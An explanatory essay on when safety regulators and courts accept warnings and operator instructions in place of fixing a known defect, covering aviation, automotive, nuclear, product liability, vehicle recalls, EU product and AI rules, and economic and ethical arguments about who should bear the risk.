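Carmakers use a graded form of operator credit. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for failures of a car's electrical and electronic systems, they rate each hazard on three scales: the severity of the possible injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability, which is the share of drivers (or other people involved) who could usually avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards with low combined ratings need only ordinary quality management.

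A power steering fault that turns the wheel toward oncoming traffic on a country road could cause a fatal head-on collision, so severity gets the top rating, S3. Cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on such roads, so exposure also gets the top rating, E4. The integrity level then depends on how likely the driver is to keep control of the car.

| Drivers who can usually avoid the harm | Controllability rating | Integrity level |
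|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | D |
| At least 90% | C2 | C |
| At least 99% | C1 | B |

An engineer could move the fault from C3 to C2 by limiting the motor's force so that most drivers can hold the wheel against it. This would lower the fault from level D to level C. Under one common set of targets, random hardware failures must occur less than once in 100 million hours at level D and less than once in 10 million hours at level C, so the allowed rate rises tenfold. Moving on to C1 leaves that target the same, but the standard then requires less rigorous development. The credit is smaller than in the aviation example, where one accepted response raised the allowed rate 10,000-fold.

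The standard assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, though manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse. For a C2 rating, its guidance accepts a test in which 20 drivers all cope with the fault. That result shows only that at least about 86% of drivers would cope, at 95% confidence, which is slightly less than the 90% the rating stands for, but it is still much better evidence than a test with five crews. Demonstrating the 99% needed for C1 would take about 300 successes in a row, so engineers generally rely on expert judgment for that rating.

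A US nuclear reactor's protection systems normally act automatically, but a plant may propose that operators take over one of these actions, for instance as a backup in case a software fault disables the automatic system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing such backups focuses on comparing the time available with the time required. Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant behaves after the fault. They estimate the time required by listing every step from the first indication in the control room to the completed action.

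If a tank would overflow after 40 minutes, and operators need three minutes to notice the problem, five to diagnose it and four to close a valve, they have a margin of 28 minutes. The guidance calls for closer review when the margin is limited, and gives less than 30 minutes as an example, so even this plan would be reviewed more closely. The plant must then validate the estimate with operators in a simulator and make sure later changes do not invalidate it.

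A 1997 Commission notice lists what the Commission's staff look for when a plant wants to replace an automatic action with a manual one. They consider the procedures, training and instruments operators would use, and conditions such as heat or radiation on the way to the equipment. They also consider whether operators could recover from a credible mistake and how long that would take. This last point is a useful addition to the aviation conditions, because people sometimes turn the wrong valve first. A 28-minute margin leaves time to correct that mistake, but a pilot with a few seconds may not have time to correct one.

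### Setting a deadline for the repair

Certifiers give the credit described so far for action taken after a failure. They must also decide how long an aircraft may fly with an existing fault, and the rules depend on whether anyone knows about it.

Some failures stay hidden. A backup pump, for example, can fail without anyone noticing while the main pump works. The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical. Where that isn't practical, under the circular they may instead limit how long the failure can last, so that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks does not exceed one in 1,000. A backup pump that fails once in 100,000 hours could therefore go 100 hours without a check. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to checks by pilots or mechanics where it is practical and reliable.

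Airlines may also let a plane take off with certain equipment they know is broken. The manufacturer can propose a list of these items, with precautions to compensate for each one, such as a crew procedure or an operating limit. If flying without the equipment makes a hazardous or catastrophic failure more likely over several flights, the manufacturer may also need to propose a time limit to the FAA. Even though the pilot knows about the defect, US lists give most items a standard repair interval of three, ten or 120 days.

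A design defect is harder to manage because it affects every aircraft of the type and the repair may not exist yet. EASA's guidance on defect correction converts the estimated risk into a period for the repair. It starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident from airworthiness causes in 10 million flight hours, and allows each aircraft a small additional risk while it waits for a repair. The permitted time is roughly:

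**hours allowed = 0.00015 ÷ chance of a catastrophe per flight hour**

If a defect would cause one catastrophe in 10 million hours, the formula allows 1,500 flight hours. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year reaches that in six months. At one in a million hours, the limit falls to 150 hours, or about three weeks. At one in 100,000, it is 15 hours, just enough to fly the aircraft back to base. An aircraft that flew 60,000 hours at the target rate would have a 0.6% chance of a fatal accident from airworthiness causes, and the risk allowed for one defect is about a fortieth of that.

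An instruction to pilots can extend the deadline for fixing a defect by lowering the estimated risk. Suppose the defect would cause one catastrophe in a million hours without an instruction. If pilots follow an instruction that prevents nine out of ten of these accidents, the manufacturer gets 1,500 hours instead of 150. If the instruction prevents only half, the manufacturer gets 300. So the deadline can depend more on how well crews comply than on what engineers know about the defect. The MAX anti-ice limit has stood for three years, which by the same arithmetic would require a remaining risk below about one catastrophe in 60 million hours.

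The basic calculation covers one aircraft, so it gives the same answer for a small fleet and a large one. The FAA's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which the agency used in 2018 to forecast further MAX crashes, also estimates the risk across the whole fleet. In simplified form, it multiplies the number of aircraft by the hours each will fly, the failure rate and the chance that the failure leads to an accident. Analysts can then factor in the number of people aboard and the share likely to die. The FAA calculates this risk for the fleet's remaining life if the defect is left uncorrected, for the next 90 days, and for the period in which airlines would carry out the planned repair.

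Fleet size can change the decision considerably. A fleet of 400 aircraft would fly 600,000 hours before a six-month deadline, so for the defect with one catastrophe in 10 million hours, the expected number of accidents would be 0.06. For a fleet of 2,000 it would be 0.3, which is roughly a one in four chance of at least one crash. Passengers on each flight face the same risk in both cases, but a regulator has a much stronger reason to shorten the deadline or ground the aircraft when the fleet is larger.

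Both methods need an estimate of how often pilots will fail to follow the instruction, which is the kind of number the FAA considers infeasible to estimate in certification. An analyst who assumes perfect compliance will set the deadline too late. A safer approach would be to start with a pessimistic figure and revise it using flight data on how crews behave.

In-service reports can also show that a procedure is not working. In August 2024, EASA published a memorandum on how to decide from such reports whether human performance problems amount to an unsafe condition, the finding that can lead to mandatory corrective action. EASA's proposed version covered cases in which a person's action was the root cause and cases in which it only contributed. Repeated crew lapses can therefore be evidence that the aircraft needs correcting, even if the manual told the crew what to do.

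## What product law requires beyond a warning

Like aviation regulators, courts have to decide how much weight to give an instruction that users don't follow. In a product liability case, they decide after the injury whether the manufacturer must pay. They don't order a redesign, but a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to redesign the product. Recall law and the EU's newer product rules are more direct, because they require a repair or set conditions for sale.

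A manufacturer may know that its product can injure people under some conditions, but the product is legally defective only if it also fails the law's test of safety. Much of the legal argument about warnings is over whether a good label can make a dangerous product pass that test.

### From obedient users to safer designs

US product liability is mostly state law. Judges often draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it.

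Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had been careful. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the section judged products by what consumers expect. But under an official note called comment j, a seller who gave a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe if users followed the warning was not defective. A seller who knew of a hazard and a cheap way to remove it could therefore avoid liability by printing a warning label instead. Comment j let sellers rely on users without any of the conditions that the FAA sets for relying on pilots.

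The third Restatement, published in 1998, reversed this. Under comment l to section 2, a seller must design a risk out of a product if that can reasonably be done and a warning would leave "a significant residuum of such risks". The comment's reasons for not relying on warnings are much the same as those behind the order of measures in safety standards, and it ends: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design."

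The new test in Section 2(b) requires that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Juries may weigh many factors, including the size and probability of the harm, production costs, repair, appearance and consumer choice. The warning is also a factor, but it no longer decides the case. An alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury does not meet the test if it would have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere.

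Not all states follow this test. *Restatement Third, Torts* reports that the overwhelming majority of courts already weighed a design's risks against its usefulness, but that requiring most plaintiffs to show a safer alternative was controversial. In Minnesota, plaintiffs do not have to prove a feasible alternative as part of their basic case, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998). *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article by South Carolina lawyers, describes an "obvious conflict" between comments j and l.

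Courts still use part of comment j, but it now helps injured people. If a seller gave no adequate warning, the plaintiff may have to show that one would have prevented the injury. Texas courts presume that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning, unless the seller proves otherwise. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written while the third Restatement was a draft, found that most courts presumed this and argued that sellers would otherwise have too little reason to warn about unavoidable risks. The presumption mainly spares plaintiffs from giving self-serving, hard-to-check testimony about what they would have done, so it is consistent with doubting that people follow the warnings they get.

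### The tyre and its label

The Texas Supreme Court considered both positions in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch Goodrich truck tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and the wheel struck his head. A 16-inch tyre can pass over the lip of the larger rim but cannot settle into place, so it will eventually burst if someone keeps inflating it.

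The tyre had a prominent yellow and red label with a picture of a worker thrown into the air and instructions never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, never to inflate it without a restraint and an extension hose, and never to lean over it. Martinez ignored all of these instructions. But his co-worker had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the rim, so Martinez believed the rim was 16 inches too. White mineral dust coated the wheel, and its size appeared only in small letters on the inner side. The co-worker testified that the shop's mounting machine was broken, although their employer said it could still have held the tyre. There was no evidence that the shop had a safety cage or an extension hose.

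Martinez's case was about the bead, the loop of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim, and he did not criticise the label. Goodrich used a "tape" bead, made of several parallel strands with the ends spliced together, which tended to break at the splice if that was the last part to slip into place. The proposed alternative was a thicker single wire, which a computer-controlled machine winds without that splice. Goodrich's own expert testified that on a rim of the wrong size, the tape bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, but the single-strand bead would hold to at least 130.

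The industry had known about the problem since at least 1972, when two trade associations, whose members included both of Goodrich's predecessor companies, discussed mismatched tyres. In 1976 one of those predecessors recorded a test in which a mismatched tyre burst at 73 pounds per square inch. The test's stated purpose was to develop evidence for lawsuits over broken beads. Goodyear began using a single-strand bead in some truck tyres in 1977, and General Tire began using one in the same type of tyre as Martinez's in 1982. Goodrich adopted it for another type in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

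According to the Texas Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument in *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), Goodrich's lawyer called the accident "an obvious misuse of the tire". In Compliance Magazine describes an early rule, from a 1963 California case, that limited liability to products unsafe for their intended use. The lawyer's argument would have been stronger under that rule. But by the 1970s this misuse was foreseeable, because the manufacturers had already seen it.

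The jury held Goodrich wholly responsible and awarded $5.5 million in compensation and $11.5 million in punitive damages. An appeals court removed the punitive damages because it found no evidence of gross negligence. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the rest by five votes to four.

The majority rejected comment j because people often fail to follow basic instructions. It held that the jury could weigh the label against evidence that competitors already used a stronger bead and that such a bead would have prevented the explosion. Goodrich replied that the stronger bead would only move the danger to the road, where the mismatched tyre would blow out. The majority agreed that an alternative with equal or greater dangers would not count as a safer design. But Goodrich's witnesses could not name anyone hurt in such a blowout, so the question was for the jury.

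Justice Nathan Hecht, writing for the four dissenters, also thought comment j was wrong. The court divided over whether the label left enough risk to require a new bead. Hecht wanted to compare the redesigned tyre with the existing tyre plus its label. Only one other person had claimed an injury from a labelled tyre, although manufacturers had made thousands of those tyres and more than 30 million 16.5-inch wheels. The stronger bead would not remove the danger, since someone could keep pumping until the bead broke. Martinez had changed about a thousand tyres and knew not to lean over one. Hecht also argued that compensating careless users makes careful ones pay higher prices.

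Hecht's comparison is the right one, because the label was part of the product that Goodrich sold. But the figures do not show that the label worked well, because nobody counted how often people tried to mount a labelled tyre on the wrong rim. If there were 10,000 labelled tyres, two injuries would be one per 5,000 tyres, which isn't clearly negligible for an explosion that can kill. Hecht also assumed that a user would obey the label but keep pumping up a tyre with the stronger bead.

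The dissent's point about the rim is harder to answer. A different rim shape could have prevented the mismatch, and a size stamped beside the valve might have alerted Martinez. Even Martinez's expert thought the rim was defective. The majority still let stand the jury's finding that it was not, partly because nobody had shown what a new shape would cost or how it would affect driving. The tire maker therefore lost the case even though it could only have reduced the hazard, while the rim maker, which could have removed it, paid only a settlement before trial.

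### When information can be enough

Comment l allows a seller to rely on adequate instructions and warnings when no alternative design can reasonably avoid the risk. In a case about a Caterpillar loader, the Texas court had already held that a product with no safer alternative is not unreasonably dangerous. Manufacturers in Texas do not have to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. The loader had a removable frame to protect the driver in a rollover, and a permanent frame would have kept it out of buildings with low ceilings.

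This exception could help the developer of a pedestrian detector that misses a few people for reasons nobody can identify. But a claimant might propose an alternative to repairing the detector, such as a second sensor or a lower top speed, so it would not be enough for the developer to show that it could not repair the detector.

Prescription drugs are a clearer case for warning instead of redesign, since changing the molecule makes a different drug. Isotretinoin treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer generally owes its warning to the doctor, who knows the patient and can judge whether the benefit is worth the risk. Section 6(d) of the third Restatement requires a direct warning to patients if the manufacturer has reason to know that no professional will be in a position to reduce the risk. This can happen in a mass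 vaccination where nobody assesses each patient.

Section 6(c) also makes a drug's design very hard to challenge. The design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew the drug's risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Isotretinoin is not defective under this test because doctors would still prescribe it to some people. Ausness notes in *When Warnings Alone Won't Do* that another law professor, Phillips, strongly criticized both provisions. Section 6(c) is harder to defend for prescription medical devices, which it also covers, because a manufacturer can change part of a device, such as the keypad on an infusion pump, without making it a different product.

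Sellers may also owe no warning to expert buyers. The law firm Hanson Bridgett traces part of the duty to warn to section 388 of the first Restatement (1934). Under that section, the duty of a supplier of dangerous goods depends on whether it has reason to think users will recognise the danger. A chemical company selling solvent by the tanker may therefore be able to rely on an experienced factory to warn its own workers. In 2008 California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a certified air-conditioning technician injured by toxic gas from heated refrigerant. It was enough that people with his training should have known about the danger, whether or not he did.

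This doctrine generally excuses a missing warning but not a poor design. Martinez was also an expert, and he won because Goodrich could have built the tire with a safer bead.

Sellers don't need to warn people that a knife is sharp, but in Texas they can be liable for a dangerous design even if the danger is obvious. The third Restatement gives the example of a garbage truck with large red warnings to keep hands and feet away from its compactor. A worker slips while jumping for the back step and loses a foot. The warning could not stop him from slipping, but a guard might have protected him. Hecht accepted this example but thought a warning might be enough for someone who put a hand into the machine on purpose.

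Another of Hecht's examples is the aerosol can, which can explode in a fire. Hecht thought a warning should be enough even if a manufacturer could redesign the can. Ausness (2014) appeals to consumer choice in *Danger Is My Business*, arguing that the public should have access to a wide range of products, including cheaper ones that are less safe.

### Why a car recall needs a repair

In the US, a statute rather than a jury settles whether a manufacturer may warn owners about a vehicle's safety defect instead of repairing it. Once the manufacturer or the government determines that the defect exists, the manufacturer must notify owners. The U.S. Code's *§ 30119. Notification procedures* requires the notice to describe the defect, assess the risk and promise a free remedy. A letter that only explained how to drive safely despite the defect would not comply.

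The original 1966 law required only notice. Congress added the duty to provide a remedy in October 1974, according to the revision notes to the U.S. Code. Under the Code, the manufacturer can now choose to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price minus depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, normally 60 days after the owner brings it in, the manufacturer must replace the vehicle or give the refund.

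A dealer notified of the defect may not deliver a new car until someone has repaired it. This is much stricter than the treatment of the 737 MAX 8 and 9, which airlines went on receiving with only an instruction in the manual. Rental companies must also stop renting out recalled cars, usually within 24 hours of the notice. If no repair is available yet, they may rent out a car only if the notice specifies a temporary alteration that eliminates the risk and they have had it made, even if they warn the customer at the counter.

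The requirement to remedy defects for free has two main exceptions. The Secretary of Transportation can exempt a manufacturer if the defect is inconsequential to safety, after giving the public a chance to comment. The requirement also does not apply to vehicles first bought more than 15 years before the notice.

The statute still relies partly on users. Owners have to read the letter and bring the car in, and most can keep driving it in the meantime. Carmakers can now deliver some repairs as software updates, as Tesla did in its 2023 Autopilot recall, and those repairs depend less on owners taking action.

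### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the old rules still govern earlier ones. The published text said "after 9 December", which left a gap for products first sold on that day, so the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Member states must put the directive into national law.

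Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person does not have to identify a better design, and a better product does not by itself prove a defect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including labels, instructions, foreseeable use and any ability of the product to keep learning after it is sold.

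Under Recital 31, part of the explanatory preamble, warnings are not "sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Labels can still affect whether a product is defective in the first place, because they help determine what safety the public can expect. But foreseeable use includes a machine operator's lapses of concentration, so the manufacturer has to consider them in the design. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was negligent, for example by not installing an update that would have prevented the harm.

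Under Recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A general notice that an AI system may act unpredictably would therefore be a weak defence. Contract terms cannot exclude liability either. But the directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data, so someone who only loses money by following an AI system's bad advice has no claim under it.

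The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was required to disclose, the product breaks a relevant mandatory safety rule, or it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not if it disclosed the defect when it sold the product.

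### Known vulnerabilities in digital products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closest to prohibiting the sale of products with known defects. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the rule that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. A manufacturer that knows a forged message can open its smart lock should repair the lock before selling it, not just advise buyers to turn off remote access.

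The ban applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. It does not cover medical devices, cars or certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

After a sale, manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about them once an update is available. Public disclosure normally follows the repair because details of an open vulnerability would help attackers as well as users. This reason for waiting does not apply to a hot engine inlet on an aircraft, since telling the pilot about it can only make the flight safer.

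### High-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a medical device. *Article 9* of the Act requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. Providers must also give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable. Unlike MIL-STD-882E, *Article 9* does not list cost as a reason to move to the next step.

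The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to include the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create risks. If a provider knows that its X-ray software misses more tumours on images from an older scanner, it must tell the hospital. This duty to disclose known defects is in addition to the duty to reduce them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems fair, because a radiologist can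 know about automation bias and still accept a wrong result at the end of a long shift. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

None of these three articles applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and national authorities. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or adds convenience.

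### The rules compared

Safety rules can also support liability claims. In the EU, an injured person can establish a presumption that a product was defective by showing that it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

| Regime | Is disclosure alone enough? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|
| US design claims under the third Restatement | Normally only if no reasonable alternative design would avoid the risk | The injured person must prove that such a design existed and that the product was not reasonably safe without it |
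| US prescription drugs under the third Restatement | Often, if the doctor receives an adequate warning | The patient must prove that the warning was inadequate or that reasonable doctors would not prescribe the drug to anyone |
| US vehicle recalls | No, unless an exception applies | The government must prove a disputed safety defect; the manufacturer must justify an exemption |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | No, if the product is otherwise defective | The injured person must prove defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions |
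| EU Cyber Resilience Act, mainly from 11 December 2027 | No, for known exploitable vulnerabilities that the ban covers | The manufacturer must assess the risks and demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; design and control measures come first, and the remaining risk must be acceptable | The provider must demonstrate compliance |

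## Economic and ethical arguments about who should bear a known defect

Either Goodrich or Roberto Martinez could have prevented Martinez's injury, Goodrich by making a stronger bead and Martinez by checking the size of the rim. In such cases, many economists would put the cost of the accident on the side that could have prevented it more cheaply, so that this side has a reason to act.

### The cheapest avoider

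The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, showed how a legal rule can leave prevention to the party for whom it costs more. In their example, an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If careless victims get no compensation, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution, expecting the victim either to prevent the accident or to lose in court. The victim then spends $50, which is $45 more than necessary. Comment j had a similar effect because it let a manufacturer that printed a warning ignore a cheap redesign.

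Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that a court decide only which side was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. The court would not calculate these costs itself. A warning doesn't always put the user in that position. Suppose a product causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Someone who reads this on the label can't tell whether they are the one, but the manufacturer can look for a safer product or for a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sold such a test with a cosmetic, users at risk could switch to another brand, and the choice could reasonably be left to them. The test would not help users at risk if the product were a life-saving drug they needed and had no substitute for.

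*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes accidents that only the injurer can realistically prevent from accidents that depend on both sides. A homeowner can do little about a water main that bursts and floods the basement, but drivers and pedestrians can both reduce the risk of a collision. If only the maker can prevent a product from failing, a warning may help people decide whether to buy the product but can't help them use it safely.

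In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) pointed out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that one side can prevent the accident alone. Often each side can only make it less likely. The aim is then to minimise the total cost of the maker's precautions, the user's precautions and the expected harm, which may involve effort from both. Shavell also noted that people can control their general habits of attention better than their momentary lapses. Some users will therefore fail even if they have every reason to be careful.

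### When a redesign becomes cheaper

Suppose a lawnmower can throw stones hard enough to injure someone. A new housing that stops the stones would add $40 to each mower's cost. Users can avoid the danger by clearing stones before they mow, which takes $20 worth of their time over the mower's life. If they don't, there is a one in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 injury over the same period, so the expected harm is $200.

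| Users who fail to clear stones | Average cost per mower with a warning | Cost per mower with the new housing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $40 |
| 5% | $29 | $40 |
| 11% | $40 | $40 |
| 25% | $65 | $40 |
| 50% | $110 | $40 |

The redesign becomes cheaper when more than about 11% of users fail to take care. In general:

**break-even share = (cost of redesign − cost of care) ÷ (expected harm without care − cost of care)**

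If the expected harm were ten times as large, the break-even share would fall to about 1%. If the redesign cost less than $20 per mower, it would be cheaper than relying on the warning even if every user obeyed it. The cost per mower can fall that low when a manufacturer sells enough units. An engineering cost of $2 million comes to $40 each for 50,000 mowers but $4 each for 500,000.

A less effective redesign is harder to justify. If the new housing prevented only 80% of the injuries, users would still need to clear stones, and the break-even share would rise to 25%. Justice Hecht made a similar objection to the stronger tyre bead, which would have reduced the danger without removing it.

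These averages don't settle who should pay for the injuries. If 5% of users are careless, 100,000 mowers would cause about five injuries, costing $1 million in total, while the redesign would cost $4 million. The manufacturer could keep the old housing, compensate all five people and still save $3 million. Compensation can weaken users' reasons to be careful, as Shavell notes, unless only those who took care receive it. But this effect is probably small for severe injuries, because few people would risk losing an eye for the money.

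### Buyers who misjudge the risk

If buyers knew the risk of every product, they would pay more for safer ones, and manufacturers would have a reason to make them. Partly because of this market pressure, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the case for product liability is weak for many products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that the market provides the safety buyers want, but acknowledges that this happens only if buyers are fully informed.

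The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that the market generally fails when buyers misjudge how reliable products are. Suppose 25% of mower buyers will fail to clear stones, but all of them expect to be careful. They will prefer the old mower because it is $40 cheaper than the safer, redesigned one and they think it will cost them only $20 in effort. That cost actually averages $65, so they lose an average of $25 each by choosing the old mower. A manufacturer that offered only the redesigned mower would lose sales. A label about flying stones might not help, because these buyers already understand the mower and misjudge only how careful they will be.

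Sellers may have no reason to reduce a risk when customers know only the average across all sellers. In Shavell's example, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which ones are clean. A restaurant that spent more on hygiene therefore couldn't charge more for its meals. The diners have knowingly accepted the risk, but Shavell argues that courts should not let the restaurants use this as a defence.

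Sellers who must pay for the harm a defect causes have a reason to prevent it, and their prices reflect the remaining risk, whatever buyers believe about it. But when a few firms dominate a market, they tend to sell too little already, and paying for all the harm would raise their prices further. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* finds that a negligence rule, which makes firms pay only if they were careless, is better when their market power is large enough.

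### People who never saw the warning

Stones thrown by the mower may also hit a neighbour. If neighbours and passers-by suffer 95% of the harm, a careless user's own expected loss is only $10, less than the $20 it costs to clear the stones. Even a user who fully understands the warning then has no selfish reason to follow it or to pay for the new housing. Making users liable to their neighbours would help only if users expect claims and can afford to pay them.

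Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that a warning not to mow among rocks should not protect a mower's manufacturer from claims by passers-by, or even by the user, because people will predictably mow there anyway. But someone who drives a mower along a road is better placed than the manufacturer to judge whether that unusual use is worth the risk.

According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), Polinsky and Shavell would make firms pay only for harm to third parties, because buyers' own risks already affect the price. The same work reports Goldberg and Zipursky's objection that buyers and third parties can be hard to tell apart. For example, it is unclear how to classify family members who breathe a smoker's smoke at home, because they may benefit from the purchase but did not necessarily choose the risk.

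### When the user's choice is a good reason

One ethical argument for disclosure is that adults should be allowed to take risks with their own safety. An arborist might want a chain saw without a tip guard, because the guard prevents some cuts. If manufacturers could sell only saws with permanent guards, the people best able to handle unguarded saws would lose a useful tool. Skill doesn't always prevent injury, though, since Martinez had changed about a thousand tyres before he was hurt.

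Waiting for a repair can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new heart monitor would save 100 patients a year but has a defect that would kill two, and a redesign would take a year. If hospitals have no other monitor, waiting would result in 98 more deaths overall. If they already have one that saves 99 and kills nobody, releasing the new one early would save one more patient and kill two. The argument for releasing early therefore depends on what people would use in the meantime, and it gets much weaker once the redesign is ready.

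Both arguments are stronger when users understand the danger, can refuse it, can act in time to avoid it, and are themselves the people at risk. Three of the products discussed so far differ on these conditions.

| User | Understood? | Could refuse? | Could act in time? | Was the one at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arborist choosing a saw without a tip guard | Probably | Yes | Only through careful technique, since kickback is sudden | Mostly |
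| Pilot of a 737 MAX with the anti-ice limit | Yes | Not easily, since the airline assigns the aircraft | Yes, but without an alert | Yes, along with the passengers |
| Nurse using the Alaris SE pump | Only if the notice reached the nurse | Only if the hospital had other pumps | Yes, before starting the pump | No, the patient was |

The arborist comes closest to a free and informed choice. Clearer instructions could help the nurse notice when the keypad doubles a digit, but they would not give the patient a choice, so the nurse's agreement is a poor reason to leave the keypad unrepaired. When an employer chooses the equipment, it seems fairer to ask the people who use it before accepting the risk, as MIL-STD-882E requires for serious and high risks.

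Calabresi and Hirschoff think that accepting a risk requires real knowledge and a real choice, and they criticise courts for not checking realistically whether injured people had either.

### Blame without control

Disclosure can also shift blame to the person nearest the accident without giving that person more control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares an operator with limited control to the front of a car, which is built to absorb the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

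One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, but the managers kept the reactor running. Workers trying to clear it accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. Misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also concluded that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

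A written instruction can make this kind of blame easier. Forgetting to turn off the anti-ice in dry air was a common slip for MAX pilots. After August 2023, it also broke a limit in the flight manual, although the limit made the switch no easier to remember.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly through a few prominent accidents, so the article can't show how often operators are blamed too much. It also includes a counterexample from the 1980s, when the press blamed the computer after a software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public.

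A user who is blamed for harm from a defect may also be partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. The next day, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver, whom police suspected of streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver's inattention doesn't excuse a design that relied on one person to watch the road while the car drove itself.

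Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many common AI safety practices, including monitoring after release, end up passing responsibility to front-line developers and users, and that the field pays too little attention to designing hazards out. This criticism seems too broad when applied to monitoring, because a developer can use the results to repair its own system. It applies better to a developer that only tells users to check the output.

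One reasonable argument for relying on the user is that some tasks need a responsible human. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and give that pilot final authority over its operation. Someone has to be able to divert the flight without waiting for approval. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way, but notes that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. A nurse can be responsible for choosing the right drug and rate while the manufacturer remains responsible for a keypad that enters a digit twice.

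### What professional codes require

Codes of ethics apply to individual engineers, including those who find a defect that their employer doesn't want to repair. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code also requires confidentiality, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires disclosure.

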